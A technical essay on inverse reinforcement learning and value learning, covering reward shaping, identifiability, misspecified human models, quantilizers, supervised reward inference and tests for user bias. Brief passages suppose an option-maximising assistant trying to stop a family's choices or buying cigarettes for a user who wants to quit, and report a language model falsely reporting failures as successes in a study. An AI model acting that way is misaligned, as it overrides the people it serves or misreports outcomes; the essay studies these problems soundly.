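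The new method did best in all three. But the version that inferred rewards never did much better than random actions and did much worse in the cramped room, so beating it does not show that inferring goals is a poor strategy in general. The experiments also did not involve real people.

People do not always want more options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised their options might try to stop them. It might also keep buying cigarettes for Carla, who wants to quit and would rather not have any in the house. The assistant would need to know something about a person's goals to tell which options they would be glad to lose.

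### Limiting how hard a machine pursues a goal

If a machine's reward function is only roughly right, another precaution is to have the machine pursue it less hard. A *quantilizer* does this by choosing at random from the best few per cent of a set of actions. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes the best actions as those with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a robot has a list of 1,000 plans that a sensible person might suggest for Ana's day. One of them would be a disaster, but an error in the reward function gives it the highest score. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring plan will choose it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% chooses among 100 plans, so it has a 1% chance of picking the disaster, compared with 0.1% if it picked at random from the whole list. In general, choosing from the top 10% makes any plan at most ten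 times as likely as it was in the original list, however wrong the reward function is.

However, the robot will usually miss the best plan even when its reward function is right. Choosing from the top 1% would give better plans if the scores were accurate, but would raise the chance of the disaster to 10%. The protection also works only if the original list contains very few dangerous plans, and somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. Small risks also add up with repeated use. If the robot drew from the top 10% of the same list every day, it would have a 63% chance of choosing the disastrous plan at least once in 100 days.

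## How far a nearly correct model of the person can mislead

How much protection a machine needs depends on how wrong its reward function is likely to be. Researchers who want better models of human error expect a nearly correct model of a person to produce a nearly correct reward function. If they are right, every advance in psychology helps somewhat. But if a slightly wrong model can produce a badly wrong reward function, nobody can rely on the result unless the model is perfect, and no one expects to have a perfect model.

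### What stays uncertain when the model is right

Even with a perfect behaviour model, an observer can infer a reward function that fails in a new situation. Suppose a driver comes to a junction where road A leads to a shop and road B leads to a park. Being at the shop is worth 1 to her, being at the park is worth 0, and she doesn't care which road she uses. With γ = 0.9, Q(A) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Q(B) = 0, so she takes road A. An observer might infer that she gets 0.9 from driving along road A and nothing from the shop. Both Q-values are unchanged, so this reward function predicts the same behaviour, including how often she takes road B by mistake under the Boltzmann formula.

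Suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that road B leads to the shop. The driver would switch to road B, but a robot car with the second reward function would keep taking road A and deliver her to the park.

The second reward function is a *shaped* version of the first. Reward shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

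The driver gains the discounted potential of the place she is going to and loses the potential of the place she is leaving. If the shop has a potential of 1 and everywhere else has 0, taking road A gains 0.9, and the reward at the shop falls from 1 to 0. On a longer journey, the gain from reaching each place cancels the loss from leaving it. Only the potential of the starting point remains, which is the same for every route, so shaping never changes how the routes compare.

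Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much a policy leaves undetermined about the reward function when a person follows a version of the Boltzmann formula that allows for their own future randomness. An observer can assign any long-run values to the states, and exactly one reward function will then fit the policy. With ten states and four actions there are 40 rewards, but the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state. A choice reflects both the reward now and the value of what follows, and the policy does not show how much comes from each.

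Some predictions are safe despite this. A toll that costs the driver 1.2 lowers Q(A) to −0.3 under both reward functions, so both predict that she will switch to road B. They also give the same prediction for any other known payment or charge that leaves the roads where they are, because the shaping terms still cancel. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly want to predict the effects of new policies, so they can sometimes do without the full reward function, although they still need to know how much drivers mind paying. A change of starting point is also safe. But Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that none of the standard behaviour models can guarantee finding the best policy after an arbitrary change in where actions lead or in how steeply the person discounts the future.

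### Watching the same person in two environments

An observer who sees the driver both before and after the roadworks can tell the two reward functions apart. Let a be how much more she likes road A than road B, and d how much more she likes the shop than the park. If the observer knows β, he can work out from the frequency of her slips how far apart the two Q values are, which gives a + 0.9d = 0.9 before the roadworks and a − 0.9d = −0.9 afterwards. Adding the equations gives a = 0, and so d = 1.

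Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two environments differ enough, and the person has the same reward function in both, the person's policies in the two environments determine that function up to a constant added to every reward. The constant is harmless because it changes the value of every option by the same amount. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the reward function with one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second would produce the same new reward function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test, in which the unknowns are the long-run values of each state in each environment. With ten states and two environments,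 there are 20 unknowns, and the observations must supply 19 independent equations.

The environments can also differ only in the discount factor, for example if the observer watches two people with the same tastes but different patience. The result is much more sensitive to measurement errors when the two discount factors are close. Suppose they are 0.90 and 0.89, and the true values are again a = 0 and d = 1. The observer should measure gaps of 0.90 and 0.89 between the roads. If they measure the second gap as 0.91 instead, subtracting the equations gives 0.01d = −0.01, so d = −1, and the observer concludes that both people dislike the shop. The same error of 0.02 after the roadworks would only have changed d from 1 to 0.99. Cao and colleagues warn that the method needs equations in which small measurement errors cause only small errors in the result.

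These results also assume a known kind of noise in the person's behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if the observer assumes only that the person acts optimally, no single experiment can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour is optimal for an indifferent person.

Christiano's complete table would include the driver's behaviour under every arrangement of the roads, so shaping is mainly a problem for real records. It is still serious, because most records show people in only one environment, and machines will often act in a different one.

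### Which errors in the model do no harm

Skalse and Abate then asked what happens when the behaviour model is wrong. They assumed that a person's policy comes from one model and that an observer with unlimited data interprets it using another. They set two standards for the inferred reward function. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order, which matters because a machine may not find the best policy and will then have to choose among the others.

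They considered the three usual behaviour models. One of them, maximum causal entropy, is the basis of maximum-entropy IRL. In this model, the person behaves as though they received a bonus for keeping their choices random, now and later.

| Model the observer assumes | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed, even if the model is right |
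| Boltzmann rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | If the person follows the Boltzmann formula with any positive β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | If only the size of the bonus for randomness is wrong |

A wrong β does little harm in the Boltzmann formula, because it only rescales the rewards. The scale can still matter if a machine averages several reward functions.

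An observer can correctly identify a person's favourite option and still misjudge how much they value the others. Suppose Ana values coffee at 1, tea at 0.9 and dishwater at 0. She picks her favourite 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, regardless of their value. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann formula with β = 2 will infer that coffee is worth 1.04 more to her than either tea or dishwater. A robot relying on this inference would rightly serve coffee, but if the coffee ran out, it would have no reason to choose tea over dishwater.

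The condition for getting the best policies right allows many random errors but few systematic ones. Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, fails it because on most days she did not take the best action. *Human irrationality* gives another example, in which a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see a larger one at the top. An observer using the Boltzmann formula infers that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better. In these simulations, accuracy depended far more on whether the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than on which kind of irrationality the person had.

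### Small errors that can become large ones

None of the models in the table can guarantee the correct optimal policies if the observer has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong. In 2023 Skalse and Abate noted that this result required an exact match, and presumed that nearly correct numbers would give similar policies. A year later they had a way to measure similarity and obtained a less reassuring result.

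Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that ranks some policies above others is at a distance of 0.5 from one that ranks all policies equally. They prove that an observer who has the discount factor even slightly wrong cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is less than 0.5. This holds for every behaviour model in which shaping leaves the policy unchanged, provided that actions affect what happens next.

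For example, the driver's true discount factor is 0.9, and her choices put road A ahead of road B by 0.9. An observer who thinks her discount factor is 0.89 needs values that satisfy a + 0.89d = 0.9. One solution is a = 0.01 and d = 1, which is almost exactly right. Another is a = 89.9 and d = −100, which means that she adores the road and loathes the shop. With her true discount factor, the second solution gives 89.9 − 90 = −0.1, which puts road B ahead even though the roads have not changed.

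The second solution requires two very large rewards that almost cancel, and the recommendation changes only if d is below −90. If the observer ruled out rewards larger than 10, positive or negative, the worst case would be a = 9.8 and d = −10. Road A would still be ahead, by 0.8 instead of 0.9, though this would fail if the destinations were swapped. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

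Distant rewards make the problem worse, without any such cancelling. A reward 100 days away keeps 37% of its value if the discount factor γ is 0.99, but only 13% if γ is 0.98. If someone gives up something today for that reward, an observer who wrongly uses 0.98 will think it is worth nearly three times as much as it is. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future differ by more than this, which makes the discount factor hard to get right.

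They proved a similar result for transition probabilities and illustrated it with a slippery floor. Suppose an attempt to step right has an equal chance of going straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so a person's behaviour there doesn't reveal which one they have. A robot with a good grip, which always moves where it intends to, should step right under the first reward function and avoid stepping right under the second. Smaller errors about the floor can mislead the robot as badly, but only if the rewards for the different outcomes are further apart. Shifting one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes the expected reward by 1 only if their rewards differ by 100.

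Their third result concerns small errors in the policy, which are unavoidable when the record is short. With β = 2, Ana makes coffee on 50.5% of mornings if she prefers coffee by 0.01, and on 49.5% if she prefers tea by 0.01. An error of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference, and no behaviour model that varies smoothly with the reward can avoid this. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because a large reward function may consist mostly of shaping and contain only a tiny preference.

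The reversal matters little in Ana's case. The distance doesn't measure how much is at stake, so it counts the reversal as the greatest possible error, even though the wrong drink would be worth only 0.01 less to her. But when a choice is hard, as between two pensions, a person may choose almost at random even though one option is much better for them, and the same small error in the model would then reverse a preference that matters.

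These are all worst-case results. Skalse and Abate explain that a single pair of reward functions that the observer could confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if nearly all other pairs cause no trouble. They conclude that researchers should be cautious when using IRL to learn preferences, examine the inferred reward functions carefully, and consider combining IRL with other data.

### Evidence that errors usually stay small

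Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had already found a worst case of their own in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they drew a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that when actions vary continuously, for any assumed model and any record of behaviour, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts yet have a reward function very far from the one the observer infers.

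In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are good. The observer sees only one choice, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 also have an odd tendency to pick numbers extremely close to 1. The range is so narrow that this tendency hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes the probability density of their choices highest at 1. The person who picked 1 could therefore value low numbers.

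Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the recorded choice. They also proved that the error stays bounded if the policies are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely never becomes more likely again. Someone who comes to like chocolate more, for example, should not at some point switch back to vanilla. The bound is

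average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

Here c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as the parameters move away from their best fit. The divergence measures how badly the assumed model's probabilities match the person's, and it is 0 when they match exactly. If c = 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, or a typical error of about 0.2. To halve that error, researchers would need to reduce the divergence to a quarter of its value.

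The condition sometimes fails even for sensible behaviour. In a small grid described by Hong and colleagues, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees someone go up cannot tell whether θ is high or low. Skalse and Abate object that it is unclear how often the condition holds, and that numerically similar reward functions can still lead to opposite policies.

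Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. The limit shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be too loose to be useful. For a person with two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 3.6. By comparison, if Ana makes coffee on 88% of mornings and a model predicts 12%, the divergence is only 1.5, even though the model has her preference exactly backwards.

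The two sets of proofs are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that the observer knows the general form of the reward function and that only one setting of its parameters fits the data best. These assumptions rule out the reward function of a driver who loves the road and hates the shop, along with every other one that shaping could make indistinguishable from the true one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much an observer can know about a person's goals in advance. Engineers can list the features that matter in route planning and limit their weights, but they cannot do this for a person's whole life.

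Their experiments support the hopeful view in simple tasks. In three grids, a simulated person could head past pools of lava to a distant goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer one worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of these people underestimated this risk and others were too short-sighted, but the observer assumed they had neither fault. The error in the inferred value rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors.

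Hong and colleagues then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The researchers started with a model of a near-perfect pilot and gradually mixed in a program that imitated the players. The estimate of the pad's position kept improving as the model came closer to the players' behaviour. There was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a huge error in the estimate.

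This is the most direct evidence from real people, but it covers only one unknown number in one game. The researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the behaviour it had to explain, whereas a psychologist would have to improve it by understanding the players. They measured the error in the inferred number, not what a machine would lose by acting on it. They acknowledge that some new environments could magnify a small disagreement between two reward functions, so they could not put a limit on that loss without knowing where the machine would be used.

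### Keeping every reward function that fits

An observer can keep every reward function compatible with the behaviour (the *feasible set*) instead of choosing one, and look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. This approach can also allow for mistakes if the observer is willing to assume a limit on how much reward the person loses by making them.

Suppose the driver takes road A before the roadworks and road B afterwards, and the observer assumes only that neither choice was more than 0.2 worse for her than the better road. The first choice implies that a + 0.9d is at least −0.2, and the second that a − 0.9d is at most 0.2. Together, these imply that d is at least −0.22. The observer can't be sure that she likes the shop better than the park, but if a robot car takes her to the shop when the roads are equally pleasant, she will lose at most 0.9 × 0.22 = 0.2.

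Here a small error in the assumption causes only a small loss. If the observer allowed for mistakes that lose her up to 0.3, the most she could lose from the trip to the shop would also rise to 0.3. This method is safer, but the observer learns less from it, and cannot tell from the two choices how much she likes the shop or whether she would rather go to the cinema. The method would be of little use for someone like Bob, whose smoking may be a very large mistake. An observer who allowed for mistakes that large could rule out hardly any account of what he wants.

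### What measurements on people could settle

The proofs show that, without further assumptions, a nearly correct model of the person does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. They do not establish how often such a model leads to a wrong reward function, and most experiments have been too simple to measure this. Researchers could measure it by giving people goals of known value, such as earning points exchangeable for money. The tasks would need several goals at once and rewards at different delays, so that an observer could confuse the value of an action with the value of its results.

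The researchers would infer each person's reward function with a range of behaviour models, from crude to detailed, and record how well each model predicted that person's choices. They would then change the task, for example by swapping where two routes lead, and calculate how many points the person would lose if a machine used each inferred reward function to act for them. The loss in the changed task is the important measure, because a reward function can explain the old choices perfectly and still lead the machine to send the driver to the park.

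If the loss fell steadily as the predictions improved, this would support the case for better models of human psychology, at least for tasks of that kind. If some models predicted people almost perfectly but still led to large losses, the worst cases would be a practical problem. If observing each person in a second environment removed most of those losses, collecting varied data would be a better use of effort than modelling human error in more detail.

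## Whether mistakes can be told from goals by learning or experiment

Researchers would not have to write down every human bias if a machine could learn to recognise people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot do so from behaviour alone, but people seem to do something similar every day without direct access to each other's thoughts. If Ana spoons salt into her coffee, takes a sip and pulls a face, anyone watching will conclude that she wanted sugar.

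### How people read each other

Armstrong and Mindermann explain this ability by shared assumptions. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must start with similar ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot have learned these from observation. Anyone watching Ana assumes that people rarely want salty coffee and that pulling a face means displeasure.

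Another explanation is that people use their own minds as a model of someone else's, which philosophers and psychologists call simulation. To understand why Ana made tea, an observer imagines standing half asleep in front of two similar tins and notices how easy it would be to pick up the wrong one. He doesn't need a theory of tiredness, because his own brain gets tired in much the same way hers does. The two explanations are compatible, since an observer who simulates Ana assumes that her goals and faults resemble his own. A machine with a very different design could not rely on that assumption.

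Eighteen-month-olds help an adult after seeing only a failed attempt, which suggests that some of the ability to tell mistakes from goals develops very early. It is less clear how accurate adults are. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude from earlier experiments that people have little trouble allowing for each other's errors. But in one of those experiments, by Evans and colleagues, nobody knew the walker's true preferences, and in another, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the observers had only three gems to choose between.

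People's judgements are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed what people said about their own values, and other research in which people overlooked some of their own biases. They compare judging rationality to social skill, which feels simple but is very hard to turn into an algorithm.

### Learning how a person plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network, with layers that imitate the step-by-step calculation of Q, to predict what a person would do given a map and a reward function. Training could adjust the network, the guessed reward functions or both until the predictions matched the person's behaviour.

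They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because Ana's coffee-hating twin also plans the same way everywhere, so they added one of two assumptions. In the first version, they knew what the person wanted in some tasks. The network learned how the person planned from those tasks, and the program then used that way of planning to infer the rewards in the others. In the second version, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person planned almost optimally. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour. Because training started near perfect planning, it was unlikely to end up at the opposite extreme.

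They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated people, who moved around grids on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. Half of the twelve kinds also made random errors. The table shows the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward function.

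| What the program assumed | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| It knows the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The person is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The person follows the Boltzmann formula | 79.7% |
| The person is always optimal | 67.0% |
| Only that the person plans in the same way everywhere | 2.6% |

The program in the last row did hardly better than one that pursued random goals, yet it predicted behaviour best, so choosing between programs by predictive accuracy would have meant choosing the worst one. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of a rational person's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. Its planner and reward function worked together, but the reward function was useless by itself.

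The two successful versions lost some accuracy because the network only approximated planning. For a rational person without random errors, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the first learned version 86.9%. But when the same person made Boltzmann errors, the exact planner's assumption was wrong and it recovered less than 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need to combine flexible learning with knowledge of particular human biases.

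Shah later discussed the results with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He had expected that knowing some of the rewards would help much more than it did. On average it made little difference, although it helped a great deal with two of the simulated people, who both discounted hyperbolically and made random errors. He could not formally define what it means to plan "in the same way" on different maps, because a planner with a separate rule for every map is technically still one planner. In practice, he had relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple patterns. By then he was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and optimising it perfectly would not work, but he still thought that a helpful machine would have to allow for human biases at some point.

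### Learning from people whose goals are known

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner in a method they call *supervised reward inference*. They train a neural network on many examples of behaviour, each paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to predict the rewards directly, much as an image classifier learns from labelled photographs.

They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network that fits the data as well as possible, the prediction approaches the average reward function of everyone who would behave in the observed way. For example, suppose the training data include 100 people who make coffee when rested and tea when tired. On tired mornings, 70 of them actually prefer coffee by 1 unit of reward but pick up the wrong tin, while the other 30 prefer tea by 1 unit. The predicted advantage of coffee on a tired morning is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a robot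 would serve coffee. It would be wrong for 30 people, but no robot with the same evidence could do better on average, and this robot doesn't need a model of how tiredness causes mistakes.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the numbers 70 and 30 come from the labels, not the behaviour. It also shows why the proof requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. If the robot were used in a town where the proportions were reversed, 70 in every 100 people would want tea but be served coffee, and their choices would not reveal the error.

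In tests with a simulated robot arm, the program watched the arm gesture towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. From these gestures it inferred rewards that let a robot learn to pick up the object and move it. That robot scored 0.82, on a scale where 1 meant reaching the goal and 0 meant ending no closer to it than at the start. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, while methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. Consistent errors did less harm than random ones, which destroy information. If an arm always heads for the mirror image of its target, the program can learn to reverse the direction. On the grids that Shah and colleagues had used, the new method did at least as well for every kind of simulated person as their version with known rewards.

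The program needed a lot of labelled data. When the arm circled the wrong place, the program scored 0.93 on reaching tasks and 0.78 on picking up and placing objects, after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the scores fell to 0.50 and 0.02. If the labels missed situations that the robot later explored, the program sometimes inferred high rewards in them by mistake.

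In a simulator, the programmer writes the rewards, so the reward labels are already known. Schwarzer and colleagues describe estimating them in other settings as an important open problem. Economists can partly solve it in laboratory tasks by paying people in lottery tickets, as Filan described to Shah. A second $100 may be worth less to someone than the first, but two tickets give exactly twice the chance of the prize. This method still assumes that people value a chance in proportion to its size, a rule Savage broke in his first answers to the choices between gambles.

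Nobody can supply such labels for a person's deepest goals. An experimenter can tell people to collect tickets, but can't assign Carla a known trade-off between her health and her cigarettes. If the experimenter asks her, the label is accurate only if her answer is, and if someone else judges for her, the label is that person's opinion. A program could instead train on laboratory tasks and then interpret her behaviour in the rest of her life, but that behaviour would be very different from the training data, so the proof would no longer apply. Supervised learning therefore moves the normative assumption from the behaviour model into the labels. This is still an improvement, because people can inspect and dispute a label more easily than the workings of a planner.

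### Errors that fade with practice

Some mistakes disappear as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that treated the early choices as settled preferences would misjudge that person's tastes.

An observer who assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero can make good recommendations simply by suggesting whatever the viewer chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the viewer's. But the observer cannot tell whether someone who watches only thrillers dislikes everything else or likes all films equally, because the viewer has no regret in either case.

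If a person's choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can count them and infer the rewards from their proportions. Suppose Ana's true preference for coffee is 1 and β = 2, but for the first 20 mornings in a new job she chooses at random because she doesn't yet know which drink suits her. After 100 mornings she has made coffee about 80% of the time, and the observer estimates her preference as ln(80/20) / 2, or about 0.7. After 1,000 mornings the estimate is about 0.96, because the 20 random mornings are a much smaller share of the record.

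The method works only if β is known and the errors fade. If a person always misjudges how long a task will take, repeating the task will not average out the error.

### Planned failures

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines persistent errors. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success and comes to favour whatever seems to work. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

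Suppose Ana is choosing between cafés. She recognises a good coffee 75% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 15% of the time. If a café serves good coffee on 60% of visits, it will seem good to her on 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 51% of them. She will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose café serves good coffee 51% of the time. The same calculation applies to every café, so for each biased person there is an unbiased person in a town with different cafés who makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues proved that no number of observed choices can tell the two apart. In their simulations, programs that saw up to 800 choices did no better than chance.

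Ana's bias does little harm because it leaves the cafés in the right order, but a stronger bias might reverse them. If she recognised only 30% of good coffees and mistook 80% of bad ones for good, a café that was good 80% of the time would seem good on 40% of visits, and one that was good 20% of the time would seem good on 70% of visits. She would settle on the worse café, and an assistant that trusted her choices would recommend it.

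The result depends on what the observer can see. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell the two users apart. A machine might be able to do the same for late deliveries or failed investments, which leave a record. It would be harder for the taste of coffee, because a person who enjoys a cup that others call bad may not be mistaken.

An observer can do more with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. In the model, the more confident users are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes, so they can stay with an inferior option forever. In one simulation, 46% of the biased users got stuck with an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time.

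Biechy and colleagues expose this bias by deliberately making the user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user keeps returning to it. When the observer could force the user to keep choosing the option, about 16 failures in a row identified the bias with 95% accuracy. When the observer could only make the option fail after the user chose it freely, the test took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user experienced about ten failures because they soon switched to other options.

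Planned failures do not always reveal a fixed bias. Suppose Ana sometimes fails to notice that a coffee is good but never mistakes a bad one for good. She and her unbiased counterpart will both recognise every planned failure, so they will keep making the same choices. If she sometimes mistakes bad coffee for good, the failures provide some evidence, but Biechy and colleagues did not work out how much. They also did not settle whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

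The test separates the two kinds of user in the model, but real people have other reasons to persist. Someone who returns to a café after sixteen bad coffees may be loyal to the owner, or may correctly expect the coffee machine to be repaired soon. Biechy and colleagues list habits, attitudes to risk and changing goals among the other explanations. A system that treated all persistence as bias would make the mistake the experiment is meant to prevent.

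They also say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive outside a simulation, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes for real users. They recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with counter-evidence the users can check. For instance, an assistant could show Ana genuine reviews of her favourite café and see whether they affect her choice. Finding a bias would not correct it or show that correcting it would make her better off.

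Some experiments can reveal a person's preferences through a well-chosen situation, without requiring any failures. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour does not reveal which they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an experimenter who knows about the optimism can tell which one they prefer.

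### Looking inside the decision

Two people who behave identically may reach their decisions in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is very unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can fold and give up the hand, or call, in which case the better hand wins the money.

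She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a short algorithm for each case. The first estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the algorithm Alice was using would know what she wanted.

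This works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the second algorithm has a variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning that really tracks Bob's. The algorithm would then call when Bob was likely to lose, which would imply that Alice wants the money after all. One wrong label can therefore reverse the goal we infer, and a brain has no labels. Philosophers call the problem of connecting internal symbols to what they stand for *symbol grounding*.

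Experiments could provide some of the connections. If a signal in Alice's brain rose whenever Bob looked confident, it would more plausibly represent his chance of winning than hers. Researchers could also watch how she played when she knew Bob's cards. If she called only when he was going to win, few people would think she was trying to win money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires many normative assumptions.

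Looking inside the brain would help most with identifying mistakes that come from false beliefs. If researchers could show that a tired Ana expected the tin in her hand to contain coffee, they would have good reason to call the tea a mistake by her own standards. They would first need to learn which signal represents an expectation of coffee, perhaps by recording her brain activity on mornings when she was wide awake and could tell them what she expected.

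### What language models have absorbed

Armstrong has suggested that language models could supply the assumptions that people share about goals and mistakes, because they learn from human writing.

Some tests show that language models can help infer goals from imperfect behaviour. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combined a language model with a method that works backwards from actions to the goals that would explain them. Across 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object, the combination was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods tested, including GPT-4 by itself. It did especially well when the person had changed their mind about where things were. But looking in the wrong cupboard is uncontroversially a mistake, and the scenarios did not test whether the person was right to want the object.

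Biechy and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the harder task of deciding whether a user was biased. From choices alone, it was right about half the time, as their proof requires. When the record included forced failures, the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers rose to 68%. Its confidence scores were more informative. When a biased user was compared with an unbiased one, the biased user got the higher score up to 92% of the time. The model could often detect the difference, but its yes-or-no answers used a poor threshold. Today's leading models are far more capable than this one or GPT-4, so these results are a poor guide to what language models can now do.

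The same researchers had Qwen3-4B play the user. They gave it a history that made it confident in an option, then told it that the option had failed. It still reported a success up to 35% of the time, and did so more often as its confidence rose, though only to a point. It always reported real successes correctly. This pattern resembles confirmation bias, although the experiment cannot show whether it came from human writing.

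A machine that infers goals needs people's judgements about errors more than it needs the errors themselves. A model can describe those judgements even if it is poor at predicting the errors. Binz, Akata and colleagues found that training a model as an assistant tends to make it worse at predicting human choices, but an assistant can still explain what the anchoring effect is and why people call it a bias. It may be less reliable on cases that no textbook discusses. If writers overlook their own biases, as the research on blind spots suggests, a model trained on their writing may fail to identify the same ones. It may also apply the assumptions of the cultures that produced most of its training text to people who do not share them.

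*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some indirect evidence on where a model's values come from. Murthy and colleagues asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated from the answers how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and being seen to care about both. They then trained two open models further on people's or other models' preferences between answers. The choice of starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of preference data or training method. Murthy and colleagues take this as a sign that the original training text has a lasting influence. But both starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the instruction training.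 The study also did not test how well models recognise other people's goals.

### A test with unfamiliar mistakes

The most informative result would be for a program to recognise a kind of mistake without having seen labelled examples of it. Researchers could give volunteers known goals, perhaps with lottery tickets as the reward, and deliberately cause different errors. Some volunteers would work in a hurry, some would receive a misleading map and some would hear an irrelevant number before naming a price. The researchers would train the program on a few of these errors and test whether it could infer the goals of people who made the others.

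Other volunteers would need good reasons for behaving oddly, such as a bonus for taking the longer route. Otherwise a program could do well by labelling every unusual choice a mistake. The researchers would count how many tickets each volunteer lost when the program chose for them, and compare this with how many they lost when human observers who had seen the same behaviour chose for them.

If the program did as well as the human observers on several unfamiliar errors, mistakes would have enough in common for a machine to learn to recognise them from a limited number of examples, as Armstrong's optimistic scenario predicts. If every new error needed its own labels, his pessimistic scenario would be closer to the truth, and researchers would have to return to listing biases one at a time.

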